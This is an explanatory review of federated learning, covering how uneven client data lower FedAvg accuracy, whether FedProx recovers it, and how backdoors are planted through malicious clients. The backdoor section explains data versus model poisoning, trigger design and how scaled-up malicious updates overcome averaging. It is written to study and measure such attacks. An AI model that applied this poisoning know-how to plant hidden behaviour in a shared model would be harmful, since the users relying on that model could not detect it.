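# How non-IID client data affect clean accuracy and backdoor success in FedAvg and FedProx

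## Federated training, uneven client data and backdoors

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations that produced them. The usual example is a phone keyboard that suggests the next word. What people type is private, but a model trained on text from a million phones will suggest better words than one trained on text from a single phone. So each phone trains a copy of the shared model on its own text and sends back only the trained copy. Hospitals or banks can do the same when the law keeps them from pooling their records.

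Because the data stay on each participant's phone, nobody can even out the differences between one phone's data and another's, which can make the shared model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Nobody can check what a participant trained on either, so an attacker could plant hidden behaviour in the model. The differences between participants' data may make this easier or harder.

### One round of federated averaging

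*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term federated learning and the federated averaging algorithm (FedAvg), which most later work starts from. A central server coordinates the participants, called clients. One round runs as follows.

1. The server picks a random fraction C of the clients and sends each of them the current shared model, in effect a long list of numbers (the weights).
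2. Each chosen client trains the model on its own data for E epochs, that is, E full passes over the data. It works through the data in batches of B examples and after each batch shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces its error.
3. Each client sends its trained model back. The difference between this model and the one the client received is its update.
4. The server averages the returned models, and the average becomes the shared model for the next round.

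The average gives more weight to clients with more data. If client k holds n_k examples and the chosen clients together hold n, then

new shared model = Σ (n_k / n) × (model returned by client k).

Three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples thus get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

The long local training in step 2 reduces communication. A client with 600 images, E = 5 and B = 10 takes 300 training steps before it sends back its model. When McMahan and colleagues distributed images of handwritten digits to clients at random, a small image network reached 99% accuracy after 20 such rounds, compared with 626 when each client took only one step per round. But long local training also gives local models time to move apart when their data differ, which is called client drift.

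Security researchers often weight clients equally instead of by dataset size. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences in federated learning, gives each of the m returned models the same weight, 1/m, because the server has to rely on each client's own report of how much data it holds. Suppose nine clients report 100 examples each and a tenth falsely reports 1,000. The tenth client's model would get 53% of the total weight (1,000/1,900) under weighting by size, compared with 10% under equal weighting.

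*Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (Li, Diao and colleagues, 2021) describes FedProx as a lightweight modification of FedAvg. FedProx adds a penalty to each client's training loss for moving away from the shared model.

### How client data differ

Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when each example is drawn separately from the same source. If someone shuffled all the photographs in a country and dealt them out to phones, each phone would hold a small but representative sample of the whole. Real phones usually hold non-IID, or heterogeneous, data. A dog breeder's phone may hold mostly pictures of dogs and a mechanic's mostly pictures of engines, so a model trained for long on either phone becomes skewed toward what its owner photographs.

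*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) classifies differences between clients' data by what varies. In label skew, the mix of classes varies. For example, phones in Australia hold pictures of kangaroos and most other phones do not. In feature skew, the inputs look different, as when two people write the same words with a different slant and stroke width. In quantity skew, some clients hold far more data than others. In harder cases, the same class looks different in different places, as houses do, or the correct label for an input depends on the user.

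Real data mix different kinds of skew. Li and colleagues plotted data from ten users in a large advertising-click dataset and found both label skew and quantity skew. Research has still concentrated on label skew. *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (2024), a survey, found that 60.3% of the papers using label skew did not mention quantity skew, even when their method of splitting the data produced it as a side effect.

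### How simulations create label skew

Most experiments divide a public dataset among simulated clients. The oldest method fixes the number of classes per client. McMahan and colleagues sorted 60,000 digit images by label, split them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, so most clients had images of only two digits. They called this split pathological and intended it as a stress test.

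A more flexible method draws each client's class mix from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) used it in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* to divide CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 training images each. A single parameter, α, sets the skew. Every client's mix approaches the overall mix as α grows, and approaches a single class as α falls to zero.

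Papers define α differently. Hsu and colleagues divide it among the classes, so with ten classes their α = 1 amounts to 0.1 for each class. *FedCM* (2021) applies the full α to every class, so its α = 1 describes a much less uneven split. Li and colleagues instead take one class at a time and draw the share of it that goes to each client, which also leaves the clients with different amounts of data.

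The table gives the expected class shares on one client for ten equally common classes, with α applied in full to each class. The distance column uses the measure from *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020), which is the sum over all classes of the absolute difference between the client's share and the overall share. It ranges from 0, a perfect match, to an upper limit of 2.

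| α for each class | Largest class | Second largest | Each of the other eight, on average | Distance from overall mix | Same split in Hsu and colleagues' α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66% | 21% | 1.5% | 1.42 | 1 |
| 1 | 29% | 19% | 6.4% | 0.70 | 10 |
| 100 | 11.5% | 11.0% | 9.7% | 0.08 | 1,000 |

On the same scale, a client with only two digits, in equal numbers, scores 1.6, and a client with only one digit scores 1.8. Depending on the convention a paper uses, "α = 1" could therefore describe a client dominated by one digit or a client with a fair spread of all ten.

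Work on defences often uses a third method, the group-probability split. *FLTrust* (2020), a paper on one such defence, divides clients into as many groups as there are classes. An example goes to the group that matches its class with probability q, and to each other group with probability (1 − q)/(M − 1), where M is the number of groups. With ten groups and q = 0.5, an image of a 5 goes to group 5 with probability 0.5 and to each other group with probability of about 0.056. Setting q to 1/M makes the data IID. The q = 0.5 split has a distance of about 0.8, so it is only slightly more skewed than the middle row of the table.

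Some datasets are already divided by client. FEMNIST, part of the benchmark collection *LEAF* (2018), contains 805,263 images of handwritten characters from 3,550 writers, each treated as a client, with 227 images on average. The skew lies mainly in handwriting style, and experimenters cannot adjust it. Studies also use FEMNIST differently. Dao and colleagues keep all 3,550 writers as separate clients, whereas Li and colleagues use only the digits and by default assign the writers at random to ten clients, which must average away much of the difference between writers' handwriting. Li and colleagues defend artificial splits because researchers can control and measure the skew, but they acknowledge that such splits may not reflect real data.

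### Backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training. The model handles ordinary inputs normally, but when an input contains a particular feature, the trigger, the model gives the label that the attacker chose, the target class. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers that recognised most cars correctly but labelled cars with racing stripes (the trigger) as birds (the target class). They call this a semantic backdoor. The stripes are part of the scene, so nobody has to edit the image. Other triggers are small pixel patterns that the attacker adds to an image.

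The attacker works through one or more clients, for example phones infected with malware. In the threat model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attacker fully controls those clients, including their data, their training settings and the weights they send back, and may change any of these from round to round. The attacker does not control the server's averaging rule or how the honest clients train. Dao and colleagues let the attacker hold 10% of all clients, while Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, consider attackers with less than 1%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that encryption hides individual updates from the server, whereas Dao and colleagues assume that the server can inspect every one.

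In data poisoning, an attacker tampers only with a client's training data, by adding mislabeled images that contain the trigger. In model poisoning, the attacker also alters the training procedure or the update itself.

The difference between data poisoning and model poisoning matters because averaging dilutes whatever a single client sends. Suppose one weight in the shared model is 2.0 and ten clients have equal influence. Nine honest clients return 2.0, and the tenth, which has trained on poisoned data, returns 3.0. The new value is (9 × 2.0 + 3.0)/10 = 2.1, a tenth of the way to where the attacker wanted it. If the attacker's client is not picked for the next round, honest training may well undo even that change. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues relied on poisoned data alone, averaging cancelled most of the malicious contribution and the backdoor soon faded. A model-poisoning attacker can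 make up for the dilution by sending a larger update. In their CIFAR-10 tests, model poisoning with 1% of the clients worked as well as data poisoning with 20%.

In practice, honest clients return different values rather than all returning 2.0. With non-IID data, some might return 1.4 and others 2.6, so the attacker's 3.0 stands out less.

### Measuring accuracy and backdoor success

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label, counting only inputs whose true class is something else. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026), a paper on backdoor defence, writes the two as

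clean accuracy = P(predicted class of x = y)

ASR = P(predicted class of T(x) = target class, given y ≠ target class),

where x is an input, y its true class and T(x) the same input with the trigger added. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) defines ASR in the same way for the federated case.

The condition on the true class keeps correct answers from counting as backdoor successes. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a pixel-pattern backdoor with "bird" as the target, data poisoning failed completely, but the measured success rate was still 10% because 10% of the images were birds.

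Even with those inputs left out, an unattacked model has a nonzero ASR because it misclassifies some inputs as the target class. Suppose a ten-class model is 90% accurate, its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, and the trigger has no effect. Its ASR is then 10%/9, or about 1.1%. At 60% accuracy, it is about 4.4%. Non-IID data, or anything else that lowers clean accuracy, can therefore raise ASR slightly without a backdoor. The increase is larger if the errors fall disproportionately on the target class.

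The trigger can also raise the ASR without any poisoning. Some attackers optimise the trigger against the shared model until it resembles features of the target class, and Dao and colleagues measured an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 with such triggers before poisoning began. An ASR of 70% would therefore be weaker evidence of a successful backdoor with an optimised trigger than with a plain patch of pixels, so every ASR should be reported with the baseline on a clean model. The ASR also depends on when it is measured. Under one defence that Dao and colleagues tested, a fixed-pattern backdoor averaged 11.3% over the last 30 rounds of the attack but had peaked at 100%.

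Backdoors tend to fade once the attacker stops, because honest clients keep training. Zhang and colleagues proposed measuring this by a backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds after the attacker's last round that the model's accuracy on the attacker's task stays above a threshold. They set the threshold at 50%, and their baseline backdoor in a next-word model fell below it after 11 rounds. Dao and colleagues use the same threshold for ASR and follow the model for 300 rounds after the attack, so a lifespan of 299 in their results means only that the backdoor was still above the threshold when the experiment ended. A backdoor can also have a lifespan of zero and still work on many triggered images. One of their CIFAR-10 backdoors never rose above 46.1% ASR, but it averaged more than a third over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

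## Why differing client data lower clean accuracy under FedAvg

Client drift is the usual explanation for FedAvg's loss of accuracy on non-IID data. Once the local models have moved apart, their average may fit the combined data poorly.

### How client drift arises

Suppose that one phone holds only pictures of cats, another holds only pictures of dogs, and both receive the same shared model.

1. Each phone computes its gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises its own error fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way. Both gradients describe the same starting weights, so if the server averaged the two models now, the result would match one training step on all the pictures together.
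2. Each phone computes its next gradient at its own new weights. The cat phone's model now leans slightly towards answering "cat". No picture on that phone penalises the lean, so the next step increases it. The dog phone's model leans the other way.
3. After hundreds of steps, each model is close to the best one for its own phone, which may be a model that gives the same answer to every picture.
4. The server averages the weights. The average of two models that each suit one phone need not suit both phones together.

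*Latent Information Sharing for Accelerating Federated Learning* (Lee, Khazaei and colleagues, 2026) describes drift as the mismatch, at a client's current weights, between the gradient of its own loss and the gradient of the loss over all clients. The mismatch grows with the skew of the data and the number of local steps. It is also systematic, as Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, so it biases the shared model instead of merely adding noise. With IID data, every client's loss is nearly the same as the overall loss, so the client models move in roughly the same direction.

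### Two clients and one weight

Take a model with a single weight, w, and two clients with equal influence:

client 1's loss = ½w²

client 2's loss = ½ · 9(w − 10)²

Client 1's loss is lowest at w = 0 and client 2's at w = 10. Client 2's loss is also nine times as steep. The gradient of the average loss is

½[w + 9(w − 10)] = 5w − 45,

which is zero at w = 9. The optimum for both clients together therefore lies much closer to client 2's optimum than to client 1's.

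Now let each client train until it reaches its own optimum. The clients return 0 and 10, and the server averages them to 5. The next round starts at 5 and ends at 5 again, and so does every later round. The average loss at 5 is 62.5, compared with 22.5 at 9. (FedAvg is FedProx at μ = 0, and a positive μ would move the result from 5 towards 9.)

If each client takes only one small step per round, FedAvg does converge to 9. Suppose w starts at 0 and the learning rate, which multiplies the gradient to give the step, is 0.1. Client 1's gradient is zero, so it stays at 0, while client 2's gradient is −90, so it moves to 9. Their average is 4.5. The next two rounds give 6.75 and 7.875, with the remaining distance to 9 halving each round.

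Between these extremes, the result depends on both the number of local steps, E, and the learning rate, η. After E steps, client 1 still has a fraction a = (1 − η)^E of its distance to 0 left to cover, and client 2 has a fraction b = (1 − 9η)^E of its distance to 10. Repeated rounds then settle at

w = 10(1 − b) / [(1 − a) + (1 − b)].

| Local steps per round | Final w at learning rate 0.1 | Final w at learning rate 0.01 |
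|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 8.39 | 8.96 |
| 5 | 7.09 | 8.85 |
| 20 | 5.32 | 8.23 |
| 50 | 5.01 | 7.15 |

In a single step, client 2 moves further because its loss is steeper. Over many steps, client 2 stops near 10 while client 1 keeps moving towards 0, so the average of their models no longer reflects the difference in steepness.

The error requires both differing data and long local training. If both clients had the same loss, they would train toward the same optimum, and averaging would do no harm. Drift causes an error here because the two losses differ in shape as well as in where their optima lie. If client 2's loss were ½(w − 10)², as steep as client 1's, the joint optimum would be 5, exactly what averaging gives. We would also expect the losses of neural networks trained on different classes to differ in both shape and optimum.

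### What convergence theory adds

*On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves that FedAvg can still reach the optimum if the learning rate falls over time. The proof covers smooth, strongly convex losses, which are bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, like those in the example. After each client has taken T steps, the bound on the expected gap between FedAvg's loss and the lowest possible loss shrinks roughly as 1/T, so doubling the number of steps roughly halves it.

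Differing data make the bound larger. When every client takes part in every round, the bound contains the quantity

B = Σ p_k²σ_k² + 6LΓ + 8(E − 1)²G²,

where p_k is client k's weight in the average, σ_k² measures the noise from training on small batches, L limits how sharply the losses curve and G limits the size of the gradients. The term Γ measures how much the clients' data differ. It is the lowest achievable overall loss minus the weighted average of the lowest losses that the clients could achieve separately. In the two-client example, each client could bring its own loss to zero but the best shared model has a loss of 22.5, so Γ = 22.5. With IID data, Γ approaches zero as the clients' datasets grow.

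The last term of B grows with the square of E − 1, so longer local training increases the bound. But it also reduces communication, because T steps require only T/E rounds. The bound therefore implies that the number of rounds needed to reach a given loss first falls and then rises as E increases. Li, Yang and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained a simple classifier on data spread unevenly over clients. They did not see it on handwritten digits when each client held images of two digits and all clients had equal amounts of data, and they did not explain why.

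They also proved that the falling learning rate is necessary in general, by constructing a regression problem on which FedAvg, with a fixed learning rate and more than one local step, settles at a distance from the optimum of at least the order of (E − 1)η. In the two-client example, the final w likewise falls short of 9 by about 3.6(E − 1)η for small learning rates, which is 0.036 for two steps at a rate of 0.01. With one step on all the local data, the shortfall is zero because FedAvg is then ordinary gradient descent. With more steps, a falling learning rate keeps the clients closer and closer to their common starting point, so the bias gradually disappears, but the smaller steps also slow training.

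These proofs do not rule out large drops in accuracy in practice. Neural networks do not have bowl-shaped loss functions, and training stops after a limited number of rounds, when a model still approaching the optimum can be as inaccurate as one that has settled in the wrong place. *Federated Learning with Uncertainty Quantification on Pseudo Label Exchange* (2026) still describes the effect of non-IID data on FedAvg as not fully settled.

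### Zhao and colleagues' early measurements

In *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration of how large the loss can be. They divided each of three datasets evenly among ten clients: handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and recordings of ten spoken keywords. Each client had all ten classes in one split, two in another and one in the most extreme. Compared with IID data, the one-class split lowered FedAvg's accuracy from 82.6% to 32.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.6% to 31.8% on the keywords, but only from 99.1% to 87.7% on the digits. With two classes per client, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 68.5%.

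To explain the loss, they compared the weights from FedAvg with those from ordinary training on the pooled data, starting from the same initial weights. They measured weight divergence, which is the size of the difference between the two sets of weights divided by the size of the weights from ordinary training. They proved that the divergence after each round is at most the sum of two terms. The first is an amplified version of the divergence left over from the previous round. The second increases with the learning rate and with the distance between each client's class mix and the overall mix. This distance, which they call the earth mover's distance, is the same one used in the earlier table of Dirichlet splits.

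They then built five splits at each of eight distances and trained on them for 500 rounds. As distance increased, weight divergence after the first round rose in every layer of the networks. Final accuracy fell with distance, as a selection of their results shows.

| Distance from overall mix | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.6% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| 0.72 | 98.5% | 80.2% | 84.1% |
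| 1.08 | 98.4% | 78.2% | 83.3% |
| 1.44 | 98.0% | 73.8% | 79.8% |
| 1.62 | 97.6% | 69.1% | 75.7% |
| 1.764 | 96.2% | 54.4% | 58.3% |
| 1.8 | 92.2% | 44.0% | 44.8% |

Most of the accuracy loss occurs when each client's images come almost entirely from one class. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 44% when each client had 5,000 images from a single class. Replacing 90 of each client's images with images of other classes, which leaves 98.2% in one class and gives a distance of 1.764, raised accuracy to 54%. Replacing 450, which gives a distance of 1.62, raised it to 69%.

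The evidence that drift causes the accuracy loss, which comes from weight divergence, is weaker than the table's evidence that the loss occurs. Two networks can have different weights and still be equally accurate, and Zhao and colleagues measured divergence after one round but accuracy after 500. Still, divergence and accuracy loss both rose with distance on all three datasets, as we would expect if drift caused the loss.

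The curve is steepest at large distances, which also explains why their remedy worked. They gave every client the same small, class-balanced set of images to train on alongside its own. With 4,000 images of a single class on each client and 4,000 shared images, equal to 10% of all client data, the distance fell from 1.8 to 0.9 and accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 44% to 74%. Sending each client a random half of the shared set, along with a model already trained on the full set, gave a similar gain. The method requires the server to have representative labelled data that it is allowed to share, which is often not the case when federated learning was chosen for privacy.

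### Recent accuracy at different levels of skew

Later studies mostly use Dirichlet splits. In *FedReason*, Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026) trained ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million weights, on ten clients for 60 rounds of two local epochs each. Lee and colleagues also used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, but with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. *CRAFT* (2026) gives results for a smaller network, ResNet-20, with 1,000 clients and 100 taking part. The results in *FedLWS* (2025) come from a ResNet-20 pretrained on images before federated training began. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes.

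| FedAvg accuracy | CIFAR-10, α = 0.1 | CIFAR-10, α = 0.5 | CIFAR-10, α = 1 | CIFAR-100, α = 0.1 | CIFAR-100, α = 0.5 | CIFAR-100, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues | 65.7% | 87.3% | – | 60.0% | 66.2% | – |
| Lee and colleagues | 67.7% | – | – | 48.3% (MobileNetV2) | – | – |
| *CRAFT* | 35.6% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 12.2% | 13.5% | 13.6% |
| *FedLWS*, pretrained | 86.7% | – | 91.3% | 64.0% | – | 66.8% |

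In the first row, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by 21.6 percentage points when α drops from 0.5 to 0.1. The three runs at α = 0.1 ended at 71.1%, 64.2% and 61.9%, so accuracy depends heavily on the random split. SCAFFOLD, a method that corrects every local step for drift, averaged 70.5% on the same splits, compared with 65.7% for these three runs, which suggests that drift causes at least part of the drop in accuracy.

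The drop is larger than Zhao and colleagues' curve would suggest. With α applied in full to each of ten classes, α = 0.5 corresponds to an average distance of about 0.92 and α = 0.1 to 1.42. Accuracy on their curve falls by only about 5 points between these distances. But their splits gave every client the same distance and the same amount of data. A Dirichlet split with the same average distance leaves some clients with almost a single class, where the curve is steepest. It can also give clients very different amounts of data. In the runs of Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues at α = 0.1, clients took from 12 to 264 local steps per round, so unequal amounts of data may account for some of the drop.

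Mild skew lowers accuracy much less. On the same curve, CIFAR-10 accuracy is about 2 points lower at a distance of 0.92 than with IID data. Comparisons across papers are too noisy to confirm a difference this small. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review, lists published CIFAR-10 accuracies for convolutional networks. These range from 64.2% to 85.6% at α between about 0.3 and 1, and are about 84.8% when the data are nearly IID. Some federated systems thus do as well under mild skew as others do on nearly IID data, so the choice of system can affect accuracy more than mild skew does.

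In *CRAFT*, for example, accuracy barely changes with α, but only because it is low throughout. With 1,000 clients holding about 50 training images each, FedAvg reached just 39% after 500 rounds, even at α = 1. The paper's own aggregation method reached 81.2% in the same setting, so the network could have learned much more. A small difference in accuracy between two values of α can therefore mean either that skew does little harm or that FedAvg trains poorly at both.

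The size of the drop also depends on the task. On CIFAR-100, accuracy in the first row falls by only 6.3 points between α = 0.5 and α = 0.1, possibly because a client with a skewed share of 100 classes still has a fair number of them, while a client with a skewed share of ten may have only one or two. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2026) compares six degrees of label skew and finds, like Zhao and colleagues, that accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls steadily while accuracy on handwritten digits hardly changes until each client has a single class. In *The Impact of Federated Learning on Distributed Remote Sensing Archives* (2026), raising the skew from 40% to 80% among eight clients with satellite or aerial images only slightly lowered the F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The paper concludes that skew did not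 affect learning on its dataset, but cautions that a larger one might give a different result.

### Pretraining, network width and local training

Pretraining reduces the accuracy lost when client data differ. In the *FedLWS* results, going from α = 1 to α = 0.1 lowers a pretrained network's accuracy by 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.8 on CIFAR-100. A pretrained model needs only small adjustments, so clients send smaller updates and their models have less opportunity to diverge. *Federated Learning with Workload Reduction through Partial Training of Client Models* (2025) provides more direct evidence. After local training on skewed data, ten clients' models had more similar internal representations if they had started from a pretrained model, and pretraining helped more when the skew was strong.

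Pretraining does not remove the problem when each client has only one class. Zhao and colleagues continued training a pretrained CIFAR-10 network with FedAvg on such clients and obtained 61.7% accuracy. This was well above the 43.9% they got from random initial weights, but below the network's accuracy before federated training.

Wider networks, which have more units in each layer, also lose less accuracy. In *Widening the Network Mitigates the Impact of Data Heterogeneity on FedAvg*, Jian and Liu (2025) trained networks of increasing width on ten clients, with IID data and with a Dirichlet split at α = 0.1. The table gives the difference in accuracy between the two, in percentage points.

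| Network and dataset | Narrowest | Second | Third | Widest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 17.4 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 44.9 | 26.7 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 44.6 | 29.1 | 18.7 | 14.8 |

The narrow networks lose about as much accuracy as Zhao and colleagues found with one class per client. This may be partly because of how α is defined. Jian and Liu split the data using the method of Hsu and colleagues. If they also used that method's convention for α, their α = 0.1 amounts to 0.01 for each class, which leaves most clients with little more than one class.

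They also explain theoretically why width helps. In a very wide network, each weight needs to change only slightly for the output to change a lot, so the clients' models stay close to their common starting point. They prove that the distance between client models and their average shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the width of the narrowest layer. In the limit of infinite width, FedAvg gives the same model as training on the pooled data. This last result also assumes that the learning rate multiplied by the number of local steps is small, the condition under which the two-client example ends close to 9. The ResNet row shows that a substantial loss can remain when networks of practical size are only made wider.

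Evidence on the length of local training is less consistent. In the two-client example, most of the harm from extra local steps comes early. At a learning rate of 0.1, increasing the steps from 1 to 20 moves the result from 9 to 5.32, but increasing them from 20 to 50 moves it only to 5.01. This may be why Zhao and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between one and five local epochs on CIFAR-10 with one class per client (43.9% and 44.4%). With 5,000 images per client and batches of 100, one epoch was already 50 steps.

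Their results for smaller batches only partly support this interpretation. Batches of ten give 500 steps per epoch. Compared with batches of 100, they lowered accuracy by 11 points when each client had one class, but raised it slightly, from 67.0% to 68.5%, when each client had two. Batch size also changes the noise in each step, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the number of steps.

In *Distributed Learning with Selective State Space Models*, Piaseczny, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly measured drift in a different kind of network that processes sequences such as text by updating a running internal state. On artificial sequences, drift increased with the number of local steps. But more drift does not necessarily mean lower accuracy after a fixed number of rounds, because extra local steps also let each client learn more before the server averages the clients' models.

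## Whether FedProx recovers the lost accuracy

The penalty in FedProx is meant to limit client drift while still allowing long local training. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018) introduced FedProx in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* and reported that it raised test accuracy over FedAvg by an average of 22 percentage points in their hardest setting. In later comparisons, FedProx's accuracy ranges from 43 points above FedAvg's to 6 points below. In the broadest of these, the average difference on image data is below 1 point for every kind of skew except the most extreme.

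### The penalty and unfinished work

Under FedAvg, client k trains to reduce F_k(w), the average loss of a model with weights w on the client's own data. Under FedProx it instead reduces

h_k(w) = F_k(w) + (μ/2)‖w − w_t‖²,

where w_t is the shared model that the client received in round t and ‖w − w_t‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. The gradient is

∇h_k(w) = ∇F_k(w) + μ(w − w_t),

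so the penalty pulls the local model back towards the shared one, and pulls harder the further the model has moved. A client starts each round at w = w_t, where the pull is zero. Its first step is therefore the same as under FedAvg, and with only one local step per round the two algorithms are identical for any μ. The penalty begins to act at the second step, which is also where drift begins. The server averages the returned models as before, and clients send nothing extra.

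How strongly a given μ acts depends on the rest of the training set-up. At learning rate η, each step cancels a fraction ημ of the distance covered so far and then adds an ordinary FedAvg step. If a client's gradient ∇F_k stayed constant over E steps, FedProx would shorten its update to

[1 − (1 − ημ)^E] / (ημE)

of its length under FedAvg. With η = 0.01 and 100 steps, that is 63% at μ = 1 and 99.5% at μ = 0.01.

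FedProx also changes what happens to slow clients. FedAvg asks every client for the same number of epochs, and some phones will not finish in time. Li, Sahu and colleagues describe dropping such clients as common practice. A FedProx server averages whatever they have completed. To cover this in their theory, they call a returned model w* γ-inexact if

‖∇h_k(w*)‖ ≤ γ‖∇h_k(w_t)‖.

γ is 0 for a client that has reached the minimum of its penalised loss and 1 for a client that has not moved. It may differ across clients and rounds.

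Accepting unfinished work does not require the penalty. At μ = 0, FedProx is simply FedAvg with the slow clients kept in.

### The two clients with a penalty

In the earlier example, two clients had the losses ½w² and ½ · 9(w − 10)². The joint optimum was w = 9, but FedAvg with full local training settled at 5.

With μ = 9 and a round starting at 5, client 1 minimises ½w² + ½ · 9(w − 5)² and returns 4.5. Client 2 minimises ½ · 9(w − 10)² + ½ · 9(w − 5)² and returns 7.5. The average is 6, so the shared model has moved towards the joint optimum of 9. Without the penalty, each client would have reached its own optimum. With it, client 1 moves a tenth of the way and client 2 moves half, because client 2's loss is steeper. The average therefore depends on the steepness of each client's loss, as the joint optimum does.

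For any μ, the clients return μw_t/(1 + μ) and (90 + μw_t)/(9 + μ). Repeated rounds settle at

w = 45(1 + μ) / (9 + 5μ),

and each round leaves a fraction

½[μ/(1 + μ) + μ/(9 + μ)]

of the remaining distance to that point.

| μ | Final w | Average loss there | Distance left after each round | w after 2 rounds from 0 | w after 20 rounds from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 62.5 | 0% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
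| 0.1 | 5.21 | 58.4 | 5% | 5.20 | 5.21 |
| 1 | 6.43 | 39.0 | 30% | 5.85 | 6.43 |
| 9 | 8.33 | 23.6 | 70% | 4.25 | 8.33 |
| 100 | 8.93 | 22.5 | 95% | 0.81 | 5.46 |

A larger μ reduces the bias but slows training. The final w reaches 9 only in the limit of infinite μ, when the model no longer moves. The best μ therefore depends on how long training lasts. After 2 rounds, μ = 1 brings w closest to 9, while after 20 rounds, μ = 9 does.

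Shorter local training also reduces the bias. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one local step, FedAvg settles at 9 and halves the remaining distance each round, so it is more accurate and faster than FedProx at μ = 9. With two steps, it settles at 8.39 and leaves 41% of the remaining distance after each round, which is still more accurate and faster than FedProx. This learning rate suits client 2's loss, so the ranking may not hold in other settings. But an experiment that compares FedProx only with FedAvg after long local training leaves out an obvious alternative. Li, Sahu and colleagues themselves describe μ as another way to set the amount of local work.

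### What the theory guarantees

The convergence proof measures how much clients differ by comparing their gradients. If f is the overall loss, then

B(w)² = (average over clients of ‖∇F_k(w)‖²) / ‖∇f(w)‖².

B is 1 when all clients have the same gradient and grows as the gradients differ more. In the example, the two gradients at w = 5 are 5 and −45, so B is about 1.6, and at w = 8.33 it is about 3.6. B grows without bound as w approaches 9, where the gradients are 9 and −9 and cancel. The proof therefore assumes a bound on B only where the overall gradient is not too small.

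Under this assumption, Li, Sahu and colleagues prove that one round of FedProx lowers the expected overall loss by at least ρ‖∇f(w_t)‖² if ρ is positive. The value of ρ depends on μ, B, γ, the curvature of the losses and the number of clients per round, K. The result also covers neural networks, but μ must then be large enough to make each client's penalised loss strongly convex. The proof also requires γB < 1 and B < √K, so when clients differ more, each must solve its local problem more accurately and more clients must take part in each round.

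For convex losses and complete local training, the proof supports setting μ ≈ 6LB² when B is well above 1 but no more than ½√K, where L limits how sharply the losses curve. This gives ρ ≈ 1/(24LB²), so doubling B quadruples the recommended μ and cuts the guaranteed progress per round to a quarter. Since B grows near the optimum, a more accurate solution needs a larger μ, as in the table. The paper's experiments use ten clients per round, which makes ½√K only 1.6, so the rule does not strictly apply to them.

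None of this shows that FedProx is better than FedAvg. The theorem gives conditions under which FedProx converges and does not cover μ = 0. Li, Sahu and colleagues note that their rates are no better than those of ordinary distributed training with one step per round. In the more recent bounds of Piaseczny and colleagues, the penalty tightens the bounds by limiting how far local models can move, but loosens them by adding μ to the curvature of the local loss.

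### Three studies in which FedProx helps

The original experiments used one artificial dataset and four real ones. Handwritten digits were split among 1,000 clients, each with examples of two digits, and handwritten letters among 200 clients, each with examples of five letters. For predicting the next character of text in Shakespeare, each of 143 speaking roles was a client, and for judging the sentiment of tweets, each of 772 accounts was a client. Ten clients took part in each round and trained for up to 20 epochs. To simulate slow devices, Li, Sahu and colleagues made 0%, 50% or 90% of the chosen clients stop after a random number of epochs. FedAvg dropped these clients and FedProx kept them.

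The 22-point accuracy gain is the average over the five datasets with 90% slow clients, though the abstract in the conference's online record of the paper gives 18.8. Li, Sahu and colleagues also ran FedProx without its penalty (μ = 0), which separates the effect of keeping the slow clients from that of the penalty. Keeping the slow clients made training faster and more stable. Adding the penalty improved it further and in some cases made a diverging run converge.

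The runs without slow clients give the best evidence for the penalty itself, because FedProx with μ = 0 is exactly FedAvg in these runs. A positive μ still made training more stable. On synthetic data, it helped most when clients differed strongly, and it could slow training when the data were IID. We would expect this pattern if the penalty works by limiting drift.

In October 2026, Piaseczny and colleagues compared nine federated algorithms on Mamba2, a state space language model. Four clients trained on text from different domains, such as encyclopedia articles, program code and academic papers. The researchers tested 72 configurations, varying the mix of domains, the model's depth, the number of local steps and how much the clients' data differed, and ran each with three random seeds. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the next word fragment better. A perplexity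 of 40 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely fragments.

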